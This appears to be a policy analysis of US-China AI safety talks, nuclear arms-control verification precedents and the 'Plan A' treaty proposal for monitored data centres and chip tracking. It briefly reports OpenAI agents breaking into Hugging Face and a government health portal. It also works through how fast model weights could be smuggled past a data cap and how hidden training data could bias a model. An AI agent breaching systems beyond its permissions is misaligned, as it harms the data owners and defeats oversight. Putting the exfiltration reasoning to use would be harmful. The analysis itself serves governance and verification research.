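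Most of this remains undecided. As of September, the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November Bessent said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

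### Why the dialogue does not slow development

None of the steps since 2024 limits the development of more capable models.

| Step | What the governments agreed or planned | What they would tell each other | Limit on developing more capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No commitment | Views on risks and governance | None |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear decisions | Nothing | None |
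| Beijing, May 2026 | To start a dialogue | Not specified | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | Regular dialogue and incident channel | Views on risks and benefits, warnings of incidents | None |
| Bessent's speech, 10 November 2026 | To compare testing practices | Ways of testing models before release | None |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions (Bessent's account) | Nothing | None |

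The American government presents its refusal to slow down as defence. Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not. After the Shenzhen meeting, he called American AI companies "our shield", in remarks quoted by The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). He argued that they must keep a substantial lead to protect the country against foreign models and the people who use them. He saw no conflict with the military understanding, which he considered unrelated to competition, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported.

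This argument is reasonable for attacks that other people carry out with weaker models, because a defender with a better model may find the flaws in its software first. But it does not cover accidents with the leader's own models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A longer lead over China would not have prevented either incident.

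Trump's objection is mainly economic. After the September summit he refused to put "brakes" on AI and said he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News. On 29 September he said he did not want to govern AI jointly with Xi, because this would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors (Lianhe Zaobao, *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*). After Shenzhen he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Some members of Congress want far more regulation. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

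Chinese officials object chiefly to the restraint that the United States imposes on China, and their complaint has hardly changed since Geneva. Two days after Bessent's speech, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) called it contradictory to promote cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. On 4 December Guo condemned a "technological iron curtain", as Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reported. These complaints neither reject nor propose a limit that both countries would accept. A follower also has a reason to be wary of a joint slowdown, since a common limit on compute or new training runs could preserve the leader's advantage. McGuire adds that China is close enough to the United States to believe that it can catch up.

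The clearest official attempt to affect the pace of Chinese AI in late 2026 was made outside the dialogue. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on AI chips. It increased scrutiny of exports to several countries to make smuggling harder. It also restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, which they had been renting in foreign data centres. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent's department therefore helped tighten the controls that China objects to while he was preparing safety talks with China.

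Anews reported that the rule had slowed the development of some Chinese models, but it named no models and gave no measurements. The report appeared less than three weeks after the rule, so it is weak evidence of a lasting effect. Chinese companies were also already moving to domestic chips. Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training the next generation of its Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Bessent said this shift was why China had ordered few H200 chips.

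A chip rule of this sort can slow the follower without its consent and without revealing how either programme works. It does not slow the leader, so it widens the gap between them without holding back the frontier. China has meanwhile proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that were trained with sensitive data and are capable of hacking. If both governments continue in this direction, they will exchange more warnings about AI but trade less of the technology.

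### Whether exchanging test methods would leak capability

Of the exchanges in the official plans, the comparison of testing practices is the most likely to pass on information about methods. Sheehan's "fine line" between testing for a dangerous ability and building it applies here. A test consists of a procedure, a set of tasks and the results, so how much would leak depends on which of these the two sides share.

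The tasks are the most sensitive thing to share. In reinforcement learning, a common way to improve AI models, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. A good hacking test provides both the tasks and the scoring, so a developer with a copy of AISI's simulated company network, for example, could use it to train a model to hack better. Sharing the tasks would also make them useless as a private test.

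Results are status information, and a laboratory can limit how much they reveal. It could report only that its model had exceeded an agreed danger level, without giving the exact score.

Procedures reveal the least. They specify when a developer must test, how many attempts a model gets, what tools it may use and who checks the results. But they can also include techniques for finding the most a model can do, such as looking for better instructions and tools and letting it work for longer. Another developer could use these to get more out of its own models. The two governments could leave them out and still agree that testers should make a serious effort to find a model's limits.

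In a 2025 paper, Bucknall and colleagues consider which areas of safety research are suitable for cooperation between rivals. They ask how far work in an area could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. For instance, a visiting researcher could copy confidential files, or a partner could hide a weakness in software that both sides use. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on verification mechanisms and on shared protocols may be suitable by these criteria.

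The US and China have good reason to work together on verification research, because a method for measuring how much compute a data centre used for training does not make any model better. Both sides also have to trust the method before they can rely on it in an agreement, so each benefits from helping to design it and looking for faults. Using the method in a working data centre is riskier than studying it, because an instrument that measures compute might also collect other information. But researchers can do much of the early work on test equipment that holds no secrets.

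Shared protocols are agreed procedures, such as when to test a model, how to document the result or how to respond to an incident. Officials can write them down without disclosing weights, code or test tasks. According to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), the American aim for the November talks was to exchange standards for testing large models. That sounds closer to sharing protocols than to sharing tasks. If so, the exchange should reveal little that would help either side build more capable models.

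The two sides could also check whether their tests agree without showing each other the tasks. Each could run its own tests on the same open-weight model, which both can download, and then compare conclusions. If American testers judged the model able to give serious help with a biological weapon and Chinese testers did not, the two groups could look for the reason in their procedures before discussing any dangerous detail.

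Better tests slow development only if developers have to act on the results. Gilad Abiri argues in his commentary for Caixin that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A shared requirement could delay a release on either side until the developer had finished its tests and dealt with the dangers they revealed. Each government would then want evidence that the other's companies were complying.

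## Nuclear precedents: missile test data and laboratory exchanges

Treaties limiting their missiles required the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to show each other enough to prove that they were keeping the limits. In the 1990s, US and Chinese weapons laboratories also worked together, mainly on guarding nuclear material, but their exchange did not limit either country's weapons.

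### What the missile treaties let each side see

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, in 1991. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers. It expired in December 2009, and its successor, New START, took effect on 5 February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017). New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Wikipedia's *New START*.

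Under both treaties, each side gave the other a database with the numbers, types and locations of its weapons and reported changes to it. Under New START, every missile and heavy bomber also had its own identifier. Inspectors could make 18 visits a year, ten to sites with deployed weapons and eight to sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the U.S. State Department. They could check identifiers against the database, so finding a single undeclared missile could expose a false declaration. Each side also monitored the other by satellite between visits, and the treaty forbade interference with the satellites. START I's system had been more complex and more expensive, the Congressional Research Service notes. It had included permanent American monitors at a Russian missile factory.

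Inspectors can count warheads without learning how they work. When the host country opened a missile for inspection, it could cover each warhead as long as inspectors could still see how many there were.

During a test flight, a missile sends its engineers measurements, called telemetry, such as its acceleration and the moment when each stage separates. A rival who can read them learns how the missile performs, including how heavy a load it can carry. START I required both sides to share recordings from every test flight, with few exceptions. New START reduced this to at most five launches a year, with equal numbers from each side, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

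Under New START's telemetry annex, which the U.S. Department of Defense has published, the side launching a missile decided beforehand whether it might share the data. If so, it announced the radio frequencies and could not encrypt the signal. It later handed over a recording, with a key for locating and decoding each measurement. On request, it also had to sell the other side playback equipment and train up to 14 people to use it. On all other launches, it could hide the signal however it liked. Neither side shared data from the re-entry vehicles, which carry the warheads back through the atmosphere. The Bilateral Consultative Commission, a joint body, settled how much data to provide for each launch in its *Agreement Number 2* (2012).

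Almost all of this was status information. Russian engineers could learn from a recording how fast an American missile accelerated, but not how to make its engine. Both countries also had decades of their own test flights to learn from, so the exchange probably did little for either side's research.

The treaties limited how many weapons each side could deploy but left both free to design better ones, and there is little sign that they slowed the technology. In January 2026 the United States had about 5,200 nuclear weapons and Russia about 5,450, down from Cold War peaks of 31,000 and 41,000. These totals include many weapons that New START did not cover, and most of the decline came before that treaty.

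Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The verification methods had worked for years, but they depended on both governments wanting the agreement.

### Why proof of compliance can make an agreement impossible

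*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives a reason to think that seemingly minor concessions to the military, such as the covers and the missing re-entry data, decide whether rivals can agree at all. It starts from the puzzle that rivals rarely agree to build fewer weapons, even though both could save money by doing so. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a state can dispel that fear by letting the other side inspect its weapons.

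In their model, one state (the builder) might develop a new weapon and another (the monitor) wants to prevent it. Without a deal, the builder tries, and the monitor may respond with war or with an arms build-up of its own. A deal saves both of them these costs. The monitor can use the saving to reward the builder for holding back, and it withdraws the reward if it discovers cheating. The builder keeps the deal if

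δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the builder's expected gain from cheating. An attempt costs k and succeeds within one period with probability λ, and success is worth G more to the builder than getting caught and punished. The left side is the builder's expected loss. S, the saving from the deal, is the most the monitor can offer as a reward. The builder loses S if the attempt succeeds, because the monitor then sees the new weapon, or if the attempt fails and the monitor detects it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ, slightly below 1, makes future gains count for less.

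In an example with invented numbers, everything in dispute is worth 100, and conflict, which is also the punishment for cheating, would destroy 10 of it. An attempt reduces the builder's payoff by 1, success is worth 40 more to the builder than conflict, and δ is 0.99. The monitor then has to detect at least 22% of unsuccessful attempts if an attempt has a 10% chance of success in each period, and at least 62% if the chance is 20%.

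Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Satellites and spies sometimes meet it. If they don't, the builder has to admit inspectors, who may learn more than whether it is cheating, such as which buildings to bomb or that the army is short of ammunition. The security requirement is that inspections must not improve the monitor's prospects in a conflict so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal.

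In the example, without inspections, the monitor can expect 50 from a conflict and the builder can expect 40. With a 10% chance of success, the deal can last only if inspections raise the monitor's figure to no more than about 57. With a 20% chance, the limit is about 53. If the builder can develop a weapon faster, inspections must therefore be closer but can reveal less about anything else. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements. But if inspections revealed only whether the builder was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

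The historical evidence comes from three settings, which by Coe and Vaynman's count account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

| Case | Could rivals check compliance without inspections? | Would inspections have exposed other secrets? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships between the world wars | Yes, through spies and the press | Inspections not needed | Limits that held for over a decade |
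| Air and land forces between the world wars | No | Yes | No agreement |
| US and Soviet missiles, SALT I | Yes, by satellite | Inspections not needed | Agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No | Yes | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Little, under narrower rules | Treaty with inspections |
| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1990–2003 | No | Yes | No lasting deal, then war |

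Between the world wars, any great power could see a rival building a battleship, but a factory that made airliners could soon switch to making bombers. Checking air and land forces would have required inspectors, which Britain did not want. Its Admiralty warned that stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know.

When inspectors ask to see too much, a party that isn't cheating can look as if it is. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The sites it protected most were Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of a security service responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding him. Saddam had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American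 officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had something to hide.

A better inspection procedure helped make agreement possible in the negotiations on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms itself. In the second round it proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there. The Soviet leadership had meanwhile concluded that its generals were exaggerating the danger of inspections. Inspections under the resulting treaty could miss some cheating, but both sides judged that they would detect enough.

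These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them. Much of the evidence is also what officials wrote at the time, and an official who dislikes an agreement for other reasons can always cite the danger of spying. Coe and Vaynman reply that opponents at home are hard to satisfy mainly because each side refuses the inspections that would satisfy them. This reply seems less convincing for New START, which failed even though both sides had accepted the inspections. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, examines why adversaries negotiate at all before turning to how they might enforce a deal.

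### What the American and Chinese laboratories did together

China had asked for American help with nuclear safety well before the laboratory exchange began. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of a warhead. Agnew took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused it because they said the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. This account is Agnew's own recollection, as retold in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* by Hecker (2026), who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997.

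Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. The locks resemble Sheehan's example of a technique that improves safety far more than capability, since they make an unauthorised explosion less likely without making a warhead more powerful. There is still some case for refusing, because a government that trusts its locks may feel free to spread its warheads more widely or keep more of them ready to fire.

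The formal exchange grew out of visits in 1994. The American participants were the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and their main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998), whose author managed Sandia's part in the exchange, reports that officials from six American agencies supervised the work. Each side paid its own costs, and no American money went to China.

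Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The largest project, a demonstration near Beijing in the summer of 1998, showed ways to guard and track nuclear material. The Chinese supplied a vault, the material and instruments to measure it. The Americans supplied sensors, accounting software and a computer for alarms and entry control. In other projects, scientists compared models of how material spreads through the atmosphere, which can help detect a nuclear test. At an August 1997 workshop, which 18 Chinese weapons scientists travelled 28 hours to attend, the Americans explained how their laboratories help the government control nuclear exports.

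Chinese caution also shaped the programme. The Americans proposed recording the tremors from mine explosions in both countries, so that analysts could tell them apart from nuclear tests. The Chinese institute responsible for nuclear testing declined, Prindle reports, because the data might have helped outsiders work out how powerful its past tests had been. This was a small-scale example of Coe and Vaynman's problem, because measurements that would help check a future test ban could also have revealed secret information about past tests.

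China received mostly safety information, such as how to secure and account for nuclear material, which does not improve a bomb. The Americans gained status information in return. Prindle writes that the US embassy valued the export workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear programme. But visitors saw only part of the programme. In October 1994, the academy tested a warhead design elsewhere in China while Hecker was touring its laboratories, and he did not know at the time.

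The Chinese scientists wanted more information about methods than they got. Their list of possible topics included shock-wave physics, computational physics and laser fusion, but the US government limited the first projects to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. These topics were the least useful to the academy's main work. Hu Side, a former head of the academy, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 staff worked on protecting material and related tasks.

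Hecker believes that China cared less about the details of particular weapons than about how American laboratories train people, organise research and check computer programs against experiments. He thinks it learned these more valuable lessons through its wider contacts with American science, which included visits, years of study in the United States and published papers. The academy later rebuilt itself along American lines. If he is right, some of the most useful information about methods was never classified, and controls on the joint projects could not have stopped it from reaching China.

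### The Cox Report and the end of the exchange

In 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox alleged that China had stolen classified information on seven American nuclear warheads and that the thefts had helped it build and test modern weapons. *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*, the chapter of the committee's report that sets out these allegations, lists contacts with American laboratory scientists, spying and the study of unclassified publications among the ways China collected information.

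Evidence supported the charge. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA material showing that China had detailed information about the W88, a modern American warhead for submarine missiles. Investigators later suspected Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos. He pleaded guilty to mishandling restricted information, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage.

Scholars at Stanford University replied that the report had some important facts wrong and drew unwarranted conclusions. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage, including basic design information on several modern American warheads, and thought this had probably sped up its weapons development. But the panel judged that China had more likely used the secrets to inform its own designs than to copy American ones, and found no sign yet that they had improved China's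 deployed missiles.

*Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* defends the joint projects, rejecting the suggestion that scientists met without supervision and pointing to elaborate controls from the start. This is hard to check from outside, and good controls on meetings do not show that nobody passed on secrets in other ways. Still, the evidence of theft is weak evidence against the official projects, because it concerns warhead designs, whereas the projects dealt with vaults, sensors and export rules.

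The exchange ended anyway when American agencies and members of Congress discouraged further contact and China cut off the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. When the two sides tried to resume in 2003, the general in charge of China's weapons research wanted a letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. According to Hecker, the American official responsible could get his government to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Cooperation continued with Chinese civilian institutes, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics the two countries improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that the Chinese nuclear expert Hui Zhang was calling for the laboratories to start again with less sensitive work.

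Neither the exchange nor its end seems to have slowed China's weapons programme. China's weapons scientists worked with Russian laboratories from the early 1990s until at least 2020. China now has perhaps 600 warheads, and the US government expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. When the exchange ended, the United States lost one of its few sources of information about the programme. Writing from Tsinghua University, Sun (2026) says in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that transparency about nuclear weapons will remain difficult in the near term, and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects.

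A limit on testing probably did more to slow the technology. China conducted only 45 or 46 nuclear tests before it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, compared with 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union. Hecker thinks China will therefore find it hard to deploy warheads much more sophisticated than the designs it tested in the 1990s. But the approaching ban gave China a reason to hurry. It conducted seven of its tests between 1992 and 1996, when the United States and Russia had already stopped, and used them to develop smaller, lighter warheads. Afterwards it invested heavily in simulations and laboratory experiments, as the United States had done.

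### Where the comparison with AI fails

Part of the missile treaties would carry over to AI. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors could number and count them, as Plan A proposes. Counting chips would reveal little about how to train a model, just as counting missiles reveals little about how to build one.

In Coe and Vaynman's cases, inspections risked exposing secrets that happened to be near the weapons, such as Saddam's security arrangements, and negotiators could sometimes steer inspections around them. With an AI training run, the activity being inspected may itself be the secret. To judge whether the run respects a limit, an inspector may need to know what data the developer is using, how it scores the model's answers and how the model is improving, and much of this is method information.

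An AI agreement modelled on the telemetry exchange would let each side share records of a few training runs and withhold the most sensitive parts. If the agreement limited training itself, the exchange could not be relied on to reveal cheating, because a cheat would share its harmless runs and withhold the forbidden one. New START avoided this problem because it limited numbers of weapons, which the two sides checked by other means, so they could safely let each other choose which launches to share.

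Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, because cyber weapons are not large objects and resemble civilian products. The same is true of AI models, whose weights can also be copied quickly. A breakthrough in method could let a covert project succeed sooner, which in their model raises the amount of detection a deal needs and reduces the exposure it can survive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI pause but leaves out this tension between detection and exposure, because it assumes that monitoring uses resources without weakening the inspected side.

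The United States and the Soviet Union were also closer to equals. Neither had much to learn from the other about building a missile, whereas an AI follower could learn a lot from a leader's training run. The laboratory exchange with China is closer to the AI case. Hecker regarded Russian scientists as peers but saw Chinese scientists as having more to learn, and Americans were correspondingly more suspicious of the exchange with China.

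A limit on AI training is more like a nuclear test ban than a cap on missiles, because training limits and test bans both restrict the experiments that lead to better designs. But a training limit would have to be verified differently, since seismometers in other countries can detect all but very small nuclear explosions and cannot detect training runs.

The sensor at the missile factory may be the most useful precedent, because it distinguished banned missiles from permitted ones without revealing other details. This was possible because the two differed physically. A training run that would break a capability ceiling might use the same chips and as much electricity as a permitted run, so an instrument would have to measure something about the computation itself to tell them apart.

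## Plan A: how a treaty with fully open research would be built

Plan A would let both governments, and nearly everyone else, see what happens inside training runs, which gets around the difficulty of telling forbidden runs from permitted ones. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as a year-by-year story to 2040, with more than a dozen detailed supplements. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), presents the plan as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the story, the American government makes only good decisions, while other governments behave as the group thinks they really would, and cheat if it benefits them. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the group calls this method "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by working out in detail how it might go.

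The group behind Plan A does not expect governments to adopt it. Its members put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who directs the group. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites 3% to 15%. He objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it takes for granted the political change that the policy needs. That is a fair criticism of the story, but it does not settle whether the design would let two governments that wanted such a deal check that the other was keeping it.

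### From the first chip count to 2040

In Plan A, the United States and China make the deal in 2029, after an American presidential election dominated by AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the plan, argues that China might accept because its leaders also worry that AI is moving too fast, and because an enforced tie would be an improvement for a country that is behind. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, relays the doubts of some readers, who think China would accept equality with the United States but not a deal that preserved an American lead. This would be a serious problem for a treaty that only froze each side's stock of chips. Plan A also gives China the American methods, so China has more reason to sign and the United States has less.

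Each government starts by declaring how many AI chips it has and where they are, and lets the other government inspect the sites. The two governments also take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, among them Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few manufacturers can make them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. The governments order these companies to deliver chips only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check that they do.

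For about six months in 2029, nobody may train large models or run large experiments, though companies can keep selling access to the models they have. Declarations and physical inspections are enough to enforce this halt without either side looking inside the other's computers, so at this stage the governments exchange status information and hardly any method information. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the early deal as a crude stopgap that the two countries put together quickly and later make more robust.

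Before training resumes, companies move their chips to licensed data centres, which the other country's auditors can enter. Monitoring equipment there records what the chips are doing. Alexander estimates that engineers would need one to two years to prepare this equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a longer and more cautious technical study, finds that checking compliance with rules for data centres looks possible within a few years, given a serious effort, but that it requires new hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified. Both estimates are longer than the six-month halt, so engineers would have to start well before the two presidents signed anything. In the scenario, the United States does invest in verification from 2027. If that work were late, the governments would have to choose between a longer halt and new training that they could not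 properly check.

Training resumes under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba still train the models and sell access to them. The two countries stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. They then use very large numbers of these AIs to work on alignment, among other problems. In the scenario this pause lasts until about 2040, when they are confident enough in the results to allow superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If alignment is still unsolved by then, the pause can continue.

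| Date in the scenario | What happens | What the two countries can see |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | The United States invests in verification equipment | Nothing new |
| 2029 | Chip declarations, inspections, joint control of new chips, a halt of about six months | Where the chips are and whether anyone is training large models |
| Early 2030s | Training at audited sites under a rising ceiling | Nearly all research, but not model weights |
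| Mid-2030s | Pause at the level of top human experts | The same |
| 2040 | Superintelligence, ten years later than in the authors' forecast without a deal | The same, until AIs take over some government functions |

The dates are assumptions that make the story concrete, but Plan A gives reasons for aiming at about a decade instead of a much longer pause. Treaties tend to break down, and one author puts the chance that this one would collapse or seriously decay within ten years at about 50%. A longer pause would also give a covert project more time to succeed. Finally, as chips and methods improve, a dangerous model might eventually need no more computing power than a university has, and the two sides could then no longer check each other.

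Kokotajlo has since said that he would change the beginning. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and seek a deal if China then races ahead. He tentatively suggests that companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He thinks research and training now take perhaps half. Such a rule would not need China's consent, and officials could enforce it without examining any training run in detail.

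### Regulators, auditors and data centres abroad

Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies rather than answering to a world regulator, and the two governments compare their rules and negotiate until the rules match. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the authors, argues that this is possible only because both sides can see the research. If inspectors alone knew what was happening at the sites and kept it secret, governments could agree on crude rules such as a cap on compute, but they would struggle to agree on which methods are safe enough to allow.

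Other countries join later and follow the rules in return for access to the AIs, a share of the wealth and some data centres on their own territory. They have little real say over the rules, although Kokotajlo thinks countries hosting data centres could bargain for more.

The auditors mainly check that the monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. They do not have to understand every experiment, because companies, academics and other governments can read the records too. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo contrasts this with a system of monthly visits, where a company could do as it liked between visits. He also thinks that a small team of auditors could mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research, whereas a rival company would have the expertise and the motive to spot it. Rivals would probably be useful critics, but they would also have a motive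 to exaggerate, so regulators would need their own experts to judge which warnings are real.

The two countries also prepare for the deal to fail. By the mid-2030s they would have far more chips than in 2029, and if they went back to racing they would advance much faster than before. Plan A's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each side can disable the other's new chips. Engineers could build chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival country. A blunter method is for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and for China to build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country would expect its rival to seize the sites and would destroy its own chips first. Both sides would keep an agreed reserve of chips elsewhere, in proportions that reflect the balance before the deal.

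Plan A uses foreign sites because an attack on a data centre near Washington or Beijing could start a major war. Canada and Mongolia would have to agree, though Kokotajlo says other countries could be used if they refused. A harder problem is that the threat becomes less believable as carrying it out becomes more damaging. A government that destroys its rival's data centres should expect to lose its own, and Kokotajlo accepts that the economic loss would be significant at first and then grow. By the mid-2030s, when AI does most of the work in the scenario's economy, a president might well tolerate a moderate breach to avoid that loss.

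### What can leave a research site

Plan A separates the data centres where companies develop models from those where customers use trained models (inference). An inference data centre runs only approved models. Customers can send it any request, but only the models' answers can leave. To check this, the inspecting side can rerun a sample of requests through the approved model on a computer it trusts and compare the answers. If a site were secretly training a new model on some of its chips, those chips' output would not match any approved model's answers.

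Customers keep a good deal of privacy. Ordinary chatbot use and most business use leave no stored record, as long as the model is somewhat behind the frontier. Work in dangerous fields, such as designing chip-making machines or doing research relevant to engineered pandemics, has to leave a log. Guards carry these logs, and some logs of less risky uses, to the research sites, where safety researchers can study them.

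All work that produces new weights happens at research data centres. Several companies' data centres share a campus. Each company still manages its own, with American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices on site. AIs that help with AI research also run there, under closer guard than other AIs because they could speed up the creation of their own successors. Records of all this work go into three databases.

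| Database | What it holds | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal | Model weights, the models' internal signals, some training data and some training settings | No human can read it directly |
| Transparent internal | All other records, including code, prompts and the AIs' written reasoning | People inside the guarded site |
| Public | Everything that enters or leaves the site, including researchers' activity and answers to outside queries | Everyone |

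Anyone could request material from the transparent internal database, and whatever leaves the site would become public. A professor in Brazil could request the code for a training run, or ask an AI at the site to summarise thousands of experiments in a short report. She could also rent compute there and run her own experiments on a half-trained model. In principle, she would have the same access as an employee of the company training the model.

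The main restriction is a cap on the data leaving the site of about 1 megabyte a second (roughly the text of a long novel), or 31.5 terabytes a year. Researchers bid for this capacity in a continuous auction. Code and research reports are small enough to pass easily, since even 100 megabytes, which is a lot of code, takes less than two minutes to send. Plan A therefore expects almost all methods to become public immediately. Weights are much larger, and Alexander writes that stealing them over the network would take decades.

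The cap alone does not achieve that. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and at 1 megabyte a second it would leave the site in 23 days. The theft would take 20 years only if the thief wanted about 630 terabytes or could use only a small part of the available space. The auction and the public copy make the second condition plausible. A thief who could use 1% of the space without attracting attention would need more than six years to get the 2-terabyte model out, and would also have to disguise the weights as ordinary research data in files that anyone can examine.

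Companies must send each finished model's weights from the research site to the inference sites over a separate connection, which has to be fast because the files are so large. A thief might have more success attacking this connection, or an inference site, than smuggling data through the public channel. The cap also does not stop distillation, which needs only the answers that customers receive.

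The opaque database also makes the research less open than the name "total research transparency" suggests, because nobody may directly read some of the training data that shape what a model does. If a company hid examples there that taught its model to favour the company's owners, outsiders would have to detect this by testing the model or by running a checking program on data they could not see. The public record of the training run's steps would show them where to look, but they might still miss it.

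### How many chips would stay hidden

All of this covers only the chips that the two governments know about. Alexander reports that the authors expect to locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. This is a forecast, since no government has yet attempted such a search. It relies on most of these chips being in data centres that each use as much electricity as a power station produces. Investigators would trace most of the others through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

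Some critics of Plan A called its search for AI chips a step towards a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the purpose is only to let both countries know where the chips are. The search would ignore laptops and small companies' servers, because Kokotajlo estimates that the useful compute outside large data centres is only about 1% of the total. The equipment is fairly cheap. The first installations would cost less than $10 billion altogether, and monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of a new data centre.

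Public information would leave investigators far short of 98.5%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists more than 500 large AI computers, using public data for 2019 to 2025, and estimates that the list covers only 10% to 20% of what exists. The treaty would give investigators much better sources, including each government's declaration, the manufacturers' books and the right to visit. But the search would still depend on those sources being honest and complete.

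Smuggled chips are the most obvious gap, because the sales record ends with a buyer who passed them on. Indictments and press investigations suggest that chips with the combined computing power of nearly 300,000 Nvidia H100s reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Much smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the true number between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute, so the total would be roughly 2 million. An unexplained 1.5% of that total would be 30,000, far less than the uncertainty of more than a million in Epoch's estimate of smuggling alone.

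This comparison is a little unfair to Plan A, because Epoch had to work from outside and most smuggled chips are probably in ordinary data centres, where China could declare them and inspectors could count them. But a Chinese government that meant to cheat would hide these chips in particular, since no American record shows that they are in China. By 2029 most chips from 2025 will be outdated, so how well governments track the chips sold between now and then matters more. A register of new chips would make the later count far more reliable, even if governments set it up before agreeing to a treaty.

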